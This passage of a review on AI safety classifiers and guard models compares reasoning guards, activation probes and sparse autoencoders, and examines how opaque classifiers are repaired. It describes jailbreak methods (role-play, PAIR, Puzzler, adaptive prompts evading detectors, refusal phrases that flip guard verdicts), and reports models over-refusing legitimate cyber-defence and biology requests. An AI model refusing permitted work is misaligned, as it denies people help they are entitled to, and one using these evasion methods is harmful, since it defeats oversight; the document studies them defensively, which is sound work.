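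LR-Guard took 0.51 seconds per prompt, which made it 19.4 times faster than ARBITER, or 10.9 times when both processed 50 prompts together. Its F1 was higher than ARBITER's in six of nine combinations of training and test data.

The researchers trained a separate component together with the part that decides. If someone asks for a reason, this component converts the stored activations into text resembling ARBITER's. That brings the total time to 2.8 seconds, but a service would take the extra time only for verdicts it wanted to explain.

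The reconstructions were close to ARBITER's text, with an average similarity between 0.83 and 0.89 on a scale from −1 to 1. One annotator compared 100 of them with the originals and judged that 72 kept the meaning of all three parts. The conclusion of the reconstructed comparison agreed with LR-Guard's label in 85. If that rate held for the 500 flags in the earlier example, about 75 of the reasons returned would not support the block.

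If LR-Guard's reasoning resembles ARBITER's, that is only weak evidence about why LR-Guard gave its verdict. ARBITER's reasoning doesn't always support its own labels, and the two models sometimes give different labels. When they differ, a perfect copy of ARBITER's reasoning would usually support a verdict that LR-Guard didn't give. LR-Guard also writes its reasoning after its verdict and never uses it as an input, so the reasoning cannot have caused the verdict. It could still describe the cause accurately if it reflected the activations that led to the verdict.

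Islam and colleagues found evidence that the learned tokens influence LR-Guard's decision. They replaced the activations at the 32 positions with ones from another prompt. If the other prompt had the same correct label, LR-Guard became more confident in that label on average, and if it had the opposite label, confidence generally fell. They did not examine the reconstructed text in this experiment.

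The component that writes the text also has access to the original prompt, so it might write a sensible case for blocking a ransomware request while making little use of the learned tokens. The researchers could check this by reconstructing the text without those tokens and measuring how much similarity remained, but they report no such control. They could also swap the activations until the verdict flipped and see whether the reconstructed text supported the new verdict.

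### Whether reasoning makes verdicts more accurate

Developers also use reasoning guards because they expect better verdicts. GuardReasoner outperformed many older guard models, but it differed from them in training data and base model as well as in reasoning. Na removed only the reasoning, training the same base models on GuardReasoner's data with and without it. Islam and colleagues made a similar comparison when they developed ARBITER. Each row below uses its own test data, so the F1 scores are comparable only within a row:

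| Base model and training | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1.24 billion parameters (Na) | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5, 220 million parameters (Na) | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, standard training (Islam and colleagues) | 83.63 | 83.94 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, ARBITER's training (Islam and colleagues) | 87.09 | Not tested |

The difference Na found on Llama is far smaller than the variation between training runs. Na treats the T5 result only as supporting evidence, because that type of model may have trouble generating verdicts after long text. The paper's conclusion extends the finding to 3 billion parameters, but Na's only comparison at that size is between the published GuardReasoner, which scored 82.50, and LeanGuard, a different kind of model that has 395 million parameters and outputs only labels. LeanGuard scored 82.90 and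 used about a hundredth of the computation of a reasoning guard with 1.24 billion parameters.

LeanGuard did especially well under a strict limit on false positives. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 44.8% of harmful items, compared with 10.1% for the reasoning guard. *Reasoning's Razor* found a similar gap.

The comparison on the 8-billion-parameter model partly supports Na. With standard training, adding a single chain of reasoning lowered F1 in all nine combinations of training and test data. ARBITER's training averages the errors separately for the reasoning, the label and the phrases, so that the long reasoning doesn't outweigh the one-word label. With that change and the two-sided reasoning, ARBITER beat the version without reasoning in eight of the nine combinations. But nobody tried the new training without reasoning, so some or all of the gain could come from the training method.

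Reasoning may also help when training data is scarce. *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025) reports that reasoning guards reached competitive results with a fraction of the data that other guards needed. It also reports that shorter reasoning could save time while maintaining performance. Na's results make this data advantage look less certain, since LeanGuard scored 81.43 after training on a quarter of GuardReasoner's examples.

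Na limits the challenge to accuracy and robustness on standard moderation tests, and accepts that a readable rationale can still be worth producing for an operator who needs an audit trail. These tests also use fixed labels such as "harmful". LeanGuard would need retraining to apply a developer's new policy, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard could apply it immediately. Na expects reasoning to help with policies that require several steps or combine several rules, but the experiments did not cover those.

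For audits, Na suggests pairing a fast classifier with a rationale generated only on request. In the captopril case, this would give the reviewer an argument to check against the policy. But the developer would still have to test the classifier itself to find out whether the word "venom" caused the block.

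## Detectors that read the model's internal activations

A guard model can write a reason that had no influence on its verdict. Other detectors write nothing and work from the guarded model's activations. These are lists of numbers, often several thousand long, that each layer of the model computes for every token and passes to the next layer. A token's list also depends on the tokens before it, so the activations at the end of the pharmacy student's question about captopril carry information about the whole question.

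### The formula for a linear probe

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

*z* = *b* + *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the activations at one token, and training sets the weights and *b*. The second line is the sigmoid function, which turns the score *z* into a number between 0 and 1 that serves as the probability of harm.

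These invented scores show the effect of averaging *z* over 16 tokens, as Cunningham and colleagues did in training:

| Scores of the 16 tokens | Average | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen at −2, one at +10 | −1.25 | 0.22 |
| Eight at +3, eight at −1 | 1 | 0.73 |

Without averaging, the single token at +10 would have a probability above 0.9999, and the system would stop the answer because of one odd token. With averaging and a threshold of 0.5, it stops only the second answer, in which half the tokens look moderately suspicious. The deployed probe's running average gives recent tokens more weight, so the position of the odd token would also matter.

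The probe takes activations from every layer of the guarded model. In tests on stored jailbreaks, it let through about 1.4% of attacks, and versions that used fewer layers let through more. Using every layer also makes the formula much longer. For a model with 7 billion parameters, *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) reports 100,352 weights in a probe of this design, compared with 3,584 in a probe that uses one layer.

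### Larger models and more labels

Wu and Wei measured how a probe's accuracy depends on the size of the model and the number of labelled examples. They trained probes on 20 models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, using between 32 and a million labels. They defined error as the probability that a probe ranks a random pair of examples, one from each class, in the wrong order, which is 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a perfect probe.

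Wu and Wei first had to build new datasets, because in many public ones the words alone reveal the label, and probes were nearly perfect after training on a few dozen examples. The new examples come in pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label. In one pair, the harmful request asks which printer can produce passable "twenty pound" notes at home, and the harmless one says "stage money" instead. For the jailbreak task, Wu and Wei put both requests in the same jailbreak template, so a probe could not score well by recognising the template.

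On a task where the probe judges whether statements are true, the results for the Qwen2.5 family of models roughly follow two formulas, with *N* for the model's parameters in billions and *D* for the number of labels:

lowest possible error = 0.15 × *N*^(−0.22)

error with *D* labels = lowest error + (0.5 − lowest error) × 3,400 / (3,400 + *D*√*N*)

The first formula implies that doubling the size of the model cuts the lowest possible error by about 14%. Together they give these values:

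| Labels | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

A developer with the smaller model gains little from using more than 100,000 labels, since the error cannot fall much below 0.10. The measured errors typically differed from the formulas by about 0.03. Formulas of the same form also fitted the other tasks, including jailbreaks, but each task needed its own constants. Wu and Wei also fitted the formulas to the smaller models in a family and used them to predict the error on the next larger model. The predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases.

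The best design also depends on the number of labels. On a model with 32 billion parameters, the single-layer probe was more accurate than the all-layer probe with fewer than about 9,100 labels, and less accurate with more.

Most of these results come from base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, while deployed probes work on models that have. Wu and Wei tested the single-layer probe on the truth task in the instruction-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and found lower errors at every size, so the trend probably carries over. The error measure also covers all thresholds, so a probe with a low error could still miss many attacks at the very strict thresholds that deployed systems use.

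### What would make a probe an explanation

A developer can use these formulas to decide how many examples to label without learning anything about what the probe responds to. Suppose the probe flags the student's question. The developer could list every product of a weight and an activation and might find that activation 2,017 in layer 14 contributed most. That list would describe the arithmetic exactly, but nobody could check it against the question, because activation 2,017 has no agreed meaning. The logistic regression in the clinical detector has the same form as the probe's formula, but its four inputs had names such as "professionalism".

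Individual token scores are somewhat more informative. If they rose sharply at "venom", the developer could investigate that word. However, the activations at "venom" also depend on the preceding words, so deleting the word and running the probe again would be a better test.

A probe explains a verdict only if it is tied to a named concept that a person can recognise in the prompt, and an intervention shows that changing the concept changes the verdict. Adding the probe's own weights to the activations doesn't show this, because the score is a weighted sum of the activations and will rise whatever the weights represent. A more informative intervention changes only the concept in the prompt, as Wu and Wei's pairs do. If a probe for harmfulness scores "twenty pound" much higher than "stage money", and the pattern holds across thousands of pairs, the probe is unlikely to be responding only to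 tone or length.

Researchers often run a different intervention, changing the guarded model's activations and observing how its answers change. This can explain why the guarded model refuses or complies, but it can't explain the detector's output. A probe can detect a pattern that the guarded model does not use, much as a doctor can diagnose measles from a rash that did not cause the disease. If a probe blocked the student's question, she would need an explanation of the probe, while a developer who wants to know why the guarded model itself refused her would need one of the model.

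### JBShield and its two concepts

*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) identifies two concepts in a model's activations and includes an intervention. It starts from random pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt. For each pair, it subtracts the harmless prompt's activations at the last token from the harmful prompt's. It then calculates the single direction that best accounts for the differences, which it calls the toxic concept. The same calculation on jailbreak prompts and plainly harmful ones gives the jailbreak concept.

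For a new prompt with activations *a*, JBShield computes two scores:

toxic score = cos(*a* − average harmless prompt, toxic direction)

jailbreak score = cos(*a* − average harmful prompt, jailbreak direction)

The cosine is 1 if two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Each score uses the layer where the two groups of prompts differ most. JBShield flags the prompt only if both scores reach their thresholds. A plain request for a toxin might have a high toxic score and a low jailbreak score, and JBShield would then leave the guarded model to refuse it.

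Zhang, Zhai and colleagues report an average detection accuracy of 95% across five models and nine kinds of attack, using only 30 jailbreak prompts for calibration. Their harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, which are easier to tell apart from jailbreaks than harmless questions about dangerous subjects such as venom.

To check what the concepts meant, the researchers listed the output words that each direction most favoured. In the model Mistral-7B, the toxic direction from plainly harmful prompts favoured "caution", "warning" and "disclaimer". The jailbreak direction varied by attack. For AutoDAN, which uses role-play, it favoured "character" and "persona". For PAIR, in which one model rewrites requests to get them past another, it favoured "yes" and "sure". For Puzzler, which hints at a request without stating it, it favoured "bekan", "occas", "CHANT" and "plaat",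 even though the researchers had removed unreadable characters from the lists.

JBShield's accuracy in detecting an attack depended little on how readable these words were. With 30 calibration prompts on Mistral-7B, it detected Puzzler with 100% accuracy using a concept that nobody can interpret, while its accuracy for PAIR was 84%.

The researchers intervened by adding the toxic direction to the guarded model's activations and subtracting the jailbreak direction. The average success rate of the attacks fell from 61% to 2%. This is good evidence that the directions, at least in combination, affect what the guarded model does, but weaker evidence that they represent toxicity and jailbreaking. Adding a direction that represented refusal would also have stopped the attacks, and "caution" and "disclaimer" are words one would expect in a refusal. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues note that earlier researchers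 often called the direction from harmless to harmful prompts the refusal direction.

### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a way to distinguish harmfulness from refusal in a model's activations. Chat systems add a few fixed tokens after the user's message to mark where it ends. The researchers compared activations at the last token of the message with those at the last added token. Harmful prompts that the model had wrongly accepted resembled other harmful prompts at the first position, but resembled accepted harmless prompts at the second. The researchers concluded that the first position mainly reflects harmfulness and the second mainly reflects refusal. Removing the added tokens also lowered Llama 3's refusal rate for harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%.

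The researchers calculated a harmfulness direction at the first position by subtracting the average activations of harmless prompts from those of harmful ones. At the second position, they calculated a refusal direction from refused and accepted prompts. Llama 3 refused up to 94% of harmless requests when they added the harmfulness direction to its activations, and up to 100% when they added the refusal direction. A refusal alone was therefore not enough to identify which of the two concepts they had changed.

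To separate the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, Zhao and colleagues attached a question to each prompt asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For "how to kill the lights in my room?", the correct answer is "No", which is also how a refusal might begin. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is much stronger evidence for the two names than JBShield's intervention, because if the names are accurate, the two directions should produce opposite answers.

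The distinction helps explain some of the guarded model's failures. With several kinds of jailbreak, the refusal signal was weak, but some prompts still had high harmfulness scores. Persuasion attacks sometimes lowered the harmfulness score too. Harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused tended to have low harmfulness scores. If the model refused the student's question even though it had a low harmfulness score, the developer could suspect that something superficial, such as an alarming word, had triggered the refusal.

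Zhao and colleagues also built a detector, Latent Guard, from the harmfulness activations. At each layer, it measures how similar a prompt is to the average of 100 harmful examples and subtracts its similarity to the average of 100 harmless ones. It flags the prompt if the mean difference across the layers is above zero. The table gives Latent Guard's accuracy in per cent on prompts that each guarded model had handled wrongly, with the accuracy of Llama Guard 3 in brackets:

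| Prompts | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks with an added string of characters | 100.0 (100.0) | 91.0 (99.2) | 100.0 (97.8) |
| Jailbreaks that use persuasion | 41.6 (0.0) | 65.0 (6.8) | 75.0 (17.8) |
| Jailbreaks that use a template | 100.0 (76.0) | 100.0 (50.0) | 53.5 (91.4) |
| Harmful requests the model accepted | 93.9 (45.5) | 59.3 (37.3) | 54.6 (59.4) |
| Harmless requests the model refused | 100.0 (84.4) | 78.5 (50.0) | 91.6 (50.0) |

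Latent Guard did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons and worse in three, which is impressive for a detector that needs 200 examples and almost no extra computation. It still wrongly flagged 21.5% of the harmless prompts in the Llama 3 test. These prompts were unusually difficult, so the table does not give its false positive rate on ordinary traffic.

This research only partly explains Latent Guard's verdicts. The evidence that its direction represents harmfulness is fairly strong, so when it flags a prompt, it is reasonable to say that the model represents the prompt as harmful. But this would tell the student little more than Llama Guard's "unsafe", because it does not identify which part of her question raised the score. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness directions differ between categories of risk, so a detector might also be able to name the category.

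### Following a prompt through the layers

Some researchers compare activations across layers instead of looking for one named direction. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) stacked the activations of many prompts into a three-dimensional array and used a standard decomposition method to reduce each prompt to 20 numbers per layer. They trained a separate classifier on each layer to distinguish jailbreaks from harmless prompts. The classifiers did this reliably in all eight models, often from the early layers onwards.

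Kadali and Papalexakis take this as a sign that the model encodes adversarial intent soon after it receives the prompt. A simpler explanation is that the classifiers recognised a style of writing. Most of the jailbreaks used role-play or told the model to ignore its rules, and the harmless prompts were not matched to them in form. To separate intent from style, they would need harmless requests inside the same templates, as in Wu and Wei's jailbreak task. The 20 numbers also have no stated meaning, so a reviewer could not check them against a prompt.

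The researchers also tested skipping layers in a version of Llama 3.1 with its refusal training removed. The system skipped a layer whenever that layer's classifier estimated the probability of a jailbreak at above 0.7. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and preserved normal answers to 94 of 100 harmless prompts. Skipping only the attention components stopped 61 jailbreaks and preserved normal answers to 92 harmless prompts.

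These figures make the intervention look more informative about jailbreaks than it is. Kadali and Papalexakis counted truncated, repetitive or incoherent answers to a jailbreak as successful defences, and skipping enough layers will damage almost any answer. Answers to harmless prompts may have stayed intact mainly because the system skipped fewer layers for them. Skipping the same number of randomly chosen layers would show whether it mattered which layers were skipped. The researchers do not claim that a layer where the two groups are easy to separate causes the jailbreak.

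*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes MTK, a detector that tracks a prompt's position relative to known examples from layer to layer. It uses a reference set of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts. At each layer, MTK ranks all 1,600 by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt, then averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless ones. If the ten closest prompts are all harmless, the average is 5.5. If 40 harmful prompts are closer than any harmless one, the average is at least 45.5.

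A prompt's trajectory is the sequence of these averages from the first layer to the last. MTK learns what trajectories look like for harmless prompts and flags unusual ones, so it can be trained without jailbreaks. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report that harmless prompts stay close to other harmless prompts throughout. Jailbreaks tend to start near harmful prompts and move towards harmless ones in later layers, sometimes going back and forth.

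The researchers tested MTK on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about making a bomb-shaped cake. On Llama 2, MTK caught 95% of jailbreaks and flagged 2% of these harmless prompts. HSF, which classifies activations from the last layer, caught 38% and flagged 32%. A quarter of MTK's harmless reference prompts also contained alarming words, which might have given it an advantage. But when the researchers added such prompts to the other detectors' training data, most of those detectors caught fewer jailbreaks as well as flagging fewer harmless prompts.

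SmoothLLM, which does not use activations, did almost as well as MTK, catching 95% and flagging 4%. The jailbreaks in this test relied on an added string of characters found by automated search, the kind of attack SmoothLLM handles best.

MTK's advantage was larger against attackers who knew how each detector worked and optimised their prompts to evade it. Four other detectors caught between 0% and 28% of these prompts, while MTK caught 76% on Llama 2 and 85% on the model Vicuna. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues argue that detectors limited to one layer, or a few, leave attackers free to change the activations in other layers. Their attack on MTK used an approximation, because ranks change in jumps and are hard to optimise directly. A better approximation might help more prompts evade MTK, so its detection rates are provisional.

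A reviewer can see from a trajectory at which layers a prompt looked unusual, but this is little help in judging an appeal. The reference prompts may help more because they are ordinary text. If the student's question was closest to requests for extracting poisons, a reviewer could read those requests and see how the question differs. The reviewer would still have to guess whether the similarity was in the subject, the wording or the apparent purpose.

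### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to replace activations that have no clear meaning with features that do. It converts the activations *a* into a much longer list of features *f*, then tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

*f* = σ(*W*₁*a* + *b*₁)

rebuilt *a* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

Training sets the constants and the two tables of weights, *W*₁ and *W*₂. The symbol σ stands for a simple function applied to each number. Training also keeps most features at or near zero for any one token, so only a few are active at a time. Researchers then name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

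A linear probe on these features could be much easier to read than one on raw activations. Its largest contribution might come from a feature named "instructions for purifying a chemical" rather than from activation 2,017, and a reviewer could look for such instructions in the student's question. Cunningham and colleagues cite attempts from 2024 and 2025 to build classifiers this way. But the probe would be only as readable as its features, and it could not use information that the autoencoder had not preserved.

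*ConceptGuard* (2025) suggests that most features extracted from a model's activations would do little to explain a detector's decisions. It trains an autoencoder on the activations for harmful prompts and sorts the resulting features into three groups. "Dead" features are rarely active, "junk" features respond to repetitive templates, and "rich" features respond to a coherent theme across different wordings. Only a small subset is rich. A detector that relied on junk features might still do well on a test set full of familiar templates.

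Choosing and naming the useful features also takes human judgement. To find features for toxic language, *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) ran a list of profane and derogatory words through autoencoders. It selected the five most strongly active features and, separately, the ten that were active on the most words. The researchers then read their automatically generated descriptions and discarded the irrelevant features, which left three to eight per layer for each method. Features chosen this way may respond to rude words and miss a polite request for help with a pathogen.

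Both *Breaking Bad Tokens* and *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) use the features to change what the guarded model writes. Success would show that the features influence the model's answers, but not that a detector built on them was accurate or that its explanations were faithful.

Even a correctly named feature may not be the one a reviewer needs. Zhao and colleagues cite 2025 research in which autoencoder features for harmfulness often corresponded to dangerous trigger words in the prompt. If such a feature responded to "venom", it could faithfully explain why a probe blocked the student's question, even though she had not asked for a toxin.

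## Whether opacity prevents repair

If a developer learned that the word "venom" had caused the block on the pharmacy student's question, the next step would be fairly clear. The developer could add harmless questions about venom to the training data, retrain the classifier and test it again. A bare score gives no such lead, so one can argue that opacity keeps developers from improving their defences:

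1. To repair an error well, a developer needs to know what caused it.
2. An opaque classifier does not show the cause.
3. Other ways of finding the cause fall short.
4. Opacity therefore makes good repairs harder.

By definition, developers cannot read the cause of an error directly from an opaque classifier. Whether this prevents repair depends on how much they need to know the cause and how well they can find it by other means.

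### Why the cause matters

The classifier may have blocked the student's question because it learned to treat "venom" as a sign of harm, because the policy doesn't cover the history of medicines, or because the threshold is too low for all biology questions. Extra training examples would help with the first problem, but the second would need a new rule.

A developer who guesses wrong about the cause can still make the error disappear. Raising the threshold far enough would unblock the student's question whatever the cause, but it would also let through more harmful requests. Adding her exact question to the training data as a harmless example might unblock it but leave the French version blocked. A good repair also corrects the other errors that share the cause and introduces few new ones.

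The developer can check for both without knowing the cause, by running several hundred related prompts, harmless and harmful, before and after the change. Knowing the cause still helps, because the developer then knows which related prompts to collect. If the classifier had reacted to an informal tone, a test set of venom questions in textbook English would miss most of the problem.

### A cause that looked obvious

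In the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate prompts that the students sent to language models. The models refused 12.2% of them, a figure that includes evasive and deliberately vague answers. The refusals came from the models themselves rather than from a classifier, and the three models date from 2024.

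Prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, 2.72 times as often as other prompts (11.2%). *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a summary for Scale AI, describes vocabulary as the strongest signal in the data. A developer who acted on that summary would make the model more tolerant of those words.

That repair would leave most of the problem in place. The published rates imply that only about 5% of the prompts contained a listed word, and that about 250 of the 291 refused prompts contained none. Campbell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by training simple models to predict which prompts would be refused. They measured how often each model ranked a refused prompt above an accepted one, for which guessing gives 0.5. The result was 0.572 using only the listed words and the users' claims of authorisation, and 0.827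 using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a whole prompt.

The researchers infer that the models react to similarity in meaning to harmful content, but they do not specify exactly what that similarity consists of. Their analysis ruled out a simple cause without identifying the real one, which supports the claim that outside methods fall short. In the keyword comparison, the researchers call the neutral prompts semantically equivalent, but they sorted existing prompts by keyword, so the two groups may also have asked for different things.

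They had more success with authorisation. The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students mentioned that they were on the defending team or otherwise had permission, against 11.6% of other prompts. When the researchers rewrote those prompts without the claim, the rate fell to 13.7%. Because the tasks stayed the same, this is much better evidence of a cause, and the researchers didn't need access to the models' internals to get it.

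### A shortcut in guard models

In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found a clearer fault in guard models by counting labels in training data. To train a guard model on responses, developers need harmless and harmful responses to the same sort of harmful prompt. They often get the harmless ones from a model that refuses and the harmful ones from a model without safety training. The labels reflect this. In the dataset WildGuardMix, 10,651 of the 21,286 responses to harmful prompts are refusals, and none of those refusals is labelled "harmful". In GuardReasoner's training data, 114 of 19,750 refusals (0.58%) are labelled "harmful".

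A response can contain a refusal and still give the harmful help, so a guard model should not judge a response harmless just because it contains refusal language. Feng and colleagues suspected that guard models had learned to do this. They added a short refusal phrase to responses already labelled harmful and changed nothing else, so the phrase must have caused any change in the verdict from harmful to harmless.

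Any added sentence might disturb a classifier a little, so the researchers repeated the test with three neutral sentences as controls. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses for which at least one of three sentences added at the start flipped the verdict. The last column shows the effect of a later repair.

| Guard model | Training data | Neutral sentences | Refusal phrases | Refusal phrases after repair |
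|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7 billion parameters | WildGuardMix | 0.71 | 37.72 | 2.85 |
| GuardReasoner, 1 billion | GuardReasoner's data | 4.98 | 21.71 | 11.70 |
| GuardReasoner, 8 billion | GuardReasoner's data | 5.67 | 15.96 | 8.51 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | Undisclosed | 4.61 | 18.09 | 0.35 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | Undisclosed | 4.26 | 6.38 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | Undisclosed | 4.96 | 8.87 | 0.35 |
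| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | Undisclosed | 3.90 | 6.03 | 0.00 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard, 8 billion | AEGIS2.0 | 5.28 | 5.57 | Not repaired |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning, 4 billion | Derived from AEGIS2.0 | 3.55 | 4.93 | Not repaired |

WildGuard was almost certainly responding to the refusal itself. Adding neutral sentences had almost no effect on its verdicts, while adding refusal phrases flipped them for more than half of the harmful responses it had originally caught. The effect also grew as the added text expressed a refusal more completely. GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before each verdict, but its smaller version still had the second-highest failure rate.

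The evidence is weaker for the larger versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard. Refusal phrases flipped the verdict on only about two percentage points more responses than neutral sentences did, a difference of six responses in a test set of 282. Some failure rates were higher when the researchers put the phrase elsewhere in the response, but they tested neutral sentences only at the start.

Feng and colleagues trace the shortcut to the training data. AEGIS2.0 includes 5,200 additional safe responses, many of which explain the danger or offer other help instead of simply refusing. The two guards trained on it or on data derived from it reacted barely more strongly to refusal phrases than to neutral sentences. This fits the explanation, although these guards also differ from WildGuard in their base models and training. Training the same model on each kind of data would be a stronger test.

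Outside researchers can show that Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard have the fault, but they cannot confirm its cause because the developers have not published the training data. The data would still be secret even if the guards came with a faithful explanation of every verdict. Where the data was public, counting labels and editing responses was enough to find the fault.

### Repairing the shortcut from the inside

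To repair the guards, Feng and colleagues did need access to their weights. They gave each attention head and each neuron a switch, left the weights themselves unchanged, and trained the switches to minimise:

loss = 10 × error of the kept components + error of the removed components + 10 × share removed

For most of the guards, the kept components had to reproduce the guard's original outputs on 150 ordinary responses. The removed components, running on their own, had to reproduce the guard's mistakes on up to 300 responses where a refusal phrase had flipped its verdict. The loss is therefore low when a small set of components implements the shortcut and the rest of the guard works normally without it. The researchers then permanently disabled that set, which made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components, depending on the guard.

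The repair reduced the average failure rate across the seven guards from 16.39% to 3.44%. On BeaverTails, a dataset not used in the repair, the average fell from 17.00% to 4.00%. The repair worked less well on GuardReasoner than on the other guards.

The average F1 barely changed, from 75.26 to 74.96. But the average share of harmful responses that the guards caught rose from 71.63% to 76.70%, so some of them must also have flagged more harmless ones. For the smaller Llama Guard 3, the published scores imply that false positives rose from about 79 to 168 of the 1,406 harmless responses. Part of its improvement therefore resembles the effect of a lower threshold. For the larger Qwen3Guard, false positives hardly changed, so the same method could remove the failures without flagging many more harmless responses.

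The failure rate is a poor guide by itself, because a guard that catches few harmful responses has few correct verdicts to flip. In another version of the repair on WildGuard, the researchers disabled only neurons. Refusal phrases at the start of a response then no longer flipped any verdicts, but F1 fell from 75.85 to 41.56.

This study is the best evidence that looking inside a classifier can help to repair it, but the switches located components that carry the shortcut without explaining what those components compute. The researchers also already knew what they were looking for. A developer with the training data could also try retraining the guard on added harmful responses that contain refusals. Feng and colleagues did not compare their repair with retraining, so it is unclear whether access to the weights gave a better result or only a quicker one.

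### Searching for shortcuts with readable rules

The audit depended on someone suspecting that refusals were a problem. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this step. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each as a small program that returns true or false for any text. For a biology classifier, it might propose "contains the name of an animal that produces venom".

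UNMASK runs each program on the training data and keeps the patterns that go with a label more often than chance would allow, in two separate portions of the data. One measure of this is the odds ratio:

odds ratio = odds of the label with the pattern / odds of the label without it

A high odds ratio shows only that the data contains a potential shortcut. To test whether the classifier uses it, UNMASK has one language model edit the pattern out of a text while keeping its meaning, and a second model check the edit. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls consistently across many pairs of original and edited texts, UNMASK counts the pattern as a shortcut the classifier relies on.

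The distinction mattered in tests on BERT and RoBERTa, two older and much smaller language models. On a task about how two sentences relate logically, UNMASK found ten patterns, of which BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on a pattern with an odds ratio of 10.01, so a developer who repaired the data because of that number would have wasted the effort. On film reviews, words of praise and blame also had high odds ratios, but the test classified none of them as shortcuts.

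The test closest to safety classification used CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or not. Classifiers trained on it can learn to associate the mention of a religion or an ethnic group with toxicity. UNMASK had no prior information about this, yet its patterns covered six of the eight groups that human annotators had marked. Ravuru and Srivastava then used the patterns to balance the data and retrained only the final layer of BERT. Accuracy on the worst-performing group of comments rose from 58.97% to 71.84%, while average accuracy fell from 92.59% to 90.99%. Earlier work with hand-labelled groups had reached 70.1% on the worst-performing group.

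With a different method of retraining, UNMASK's patterns did worse than a list of words associated with the labels (65.96% against 69.34%). The classifier made fewer mistakes on harmless comments that mentioned the groups but missed more of the toxic comments aimed at them. A safety team that measured only false positives could make the same trade without noticing.

UNMASK can find only what a short program can detect. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that it cannot find shortcuts based on topic or style, and it would probably also miss the harm-like region that Campbell and colleagues describe. It can easily find refusal phrases. When Ravuru and Srivastava ran the search on a set of human preferences between model answers, refusal language stood out in the safety portion, with an odds ratio of 161 for apologetic refusals. No published test has used UNMASK on a deployed guard model, so it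 is still a reasonable guess that it would help with jailbreak defences.

### Repairs made without looking inside

Anthropic's recent changes to its classifiers are evidence against the argument that opacity prevents repair, because the company made them without reporting any explanation of individual verdicts. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, took advice from experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. The August 2026 update that followed cut biology fallbacks on Fable 5 by about 85%.

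The company could do this because it already knew that most of the blocks came from its own decision to block almost all biology at launch. An explanation that pointed to the word "haemoglobin" in a question about lab results would have added little. The case shows that a developer can repair an opaque classifier when the fault lies in the policy, but not that it can repair a fault whose cause is unknown. The quality of the repair is also hard to judge without a figure for missed harmful requests.

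The June 2026 cybersecurity update addressed a missed attack, a technique Amazon researchers had used to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had a retrained classifier ready 18 days after the US government restricted the model over the researchers' report. The new classifier stopped the technique almost every time but flagged harmless coding and debugging more often.

If the argument is right, this side effect is to be expected. A developer who knows which attack got through, but not why the classifier missed it, has an obvious remedy in training on examples of the attack, and the classifier may then learn features that ordinary debugging shares. But the tasks themselves may overlap. According to Anthropic, the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, which the company had chosen to block as part of its safety margin. Finding a weakness in code is similar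 to debugging it, and an explanation of the classifier's earlier decisions would not have changed that.

The margin helps a developer cope with errors whose causes it doesn't know. In its account of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic describes widening the margin to be more confident that the classifiers catch harmful requests. A wider margin protects against missed attacks whatever their cause, but it also means that more requests from legitimate users are flagged.

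Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity scores how much a technique adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. These scores likewise don't depend on why the classifier failed, so a safety team can decide which fault to repair first without knowing the cause.

### Red-teaming results from one design to the next

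Red-teaming has produced a longer record of repairs. Cunningham and colleagues turned to the exchange classifier after finding that attackers could get past Anthropic's older classifiers by scattering a request through a longer text or having the model disguise its answer.

An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions on weapons, each at least half as detailed as the answer from a model without safeguards.

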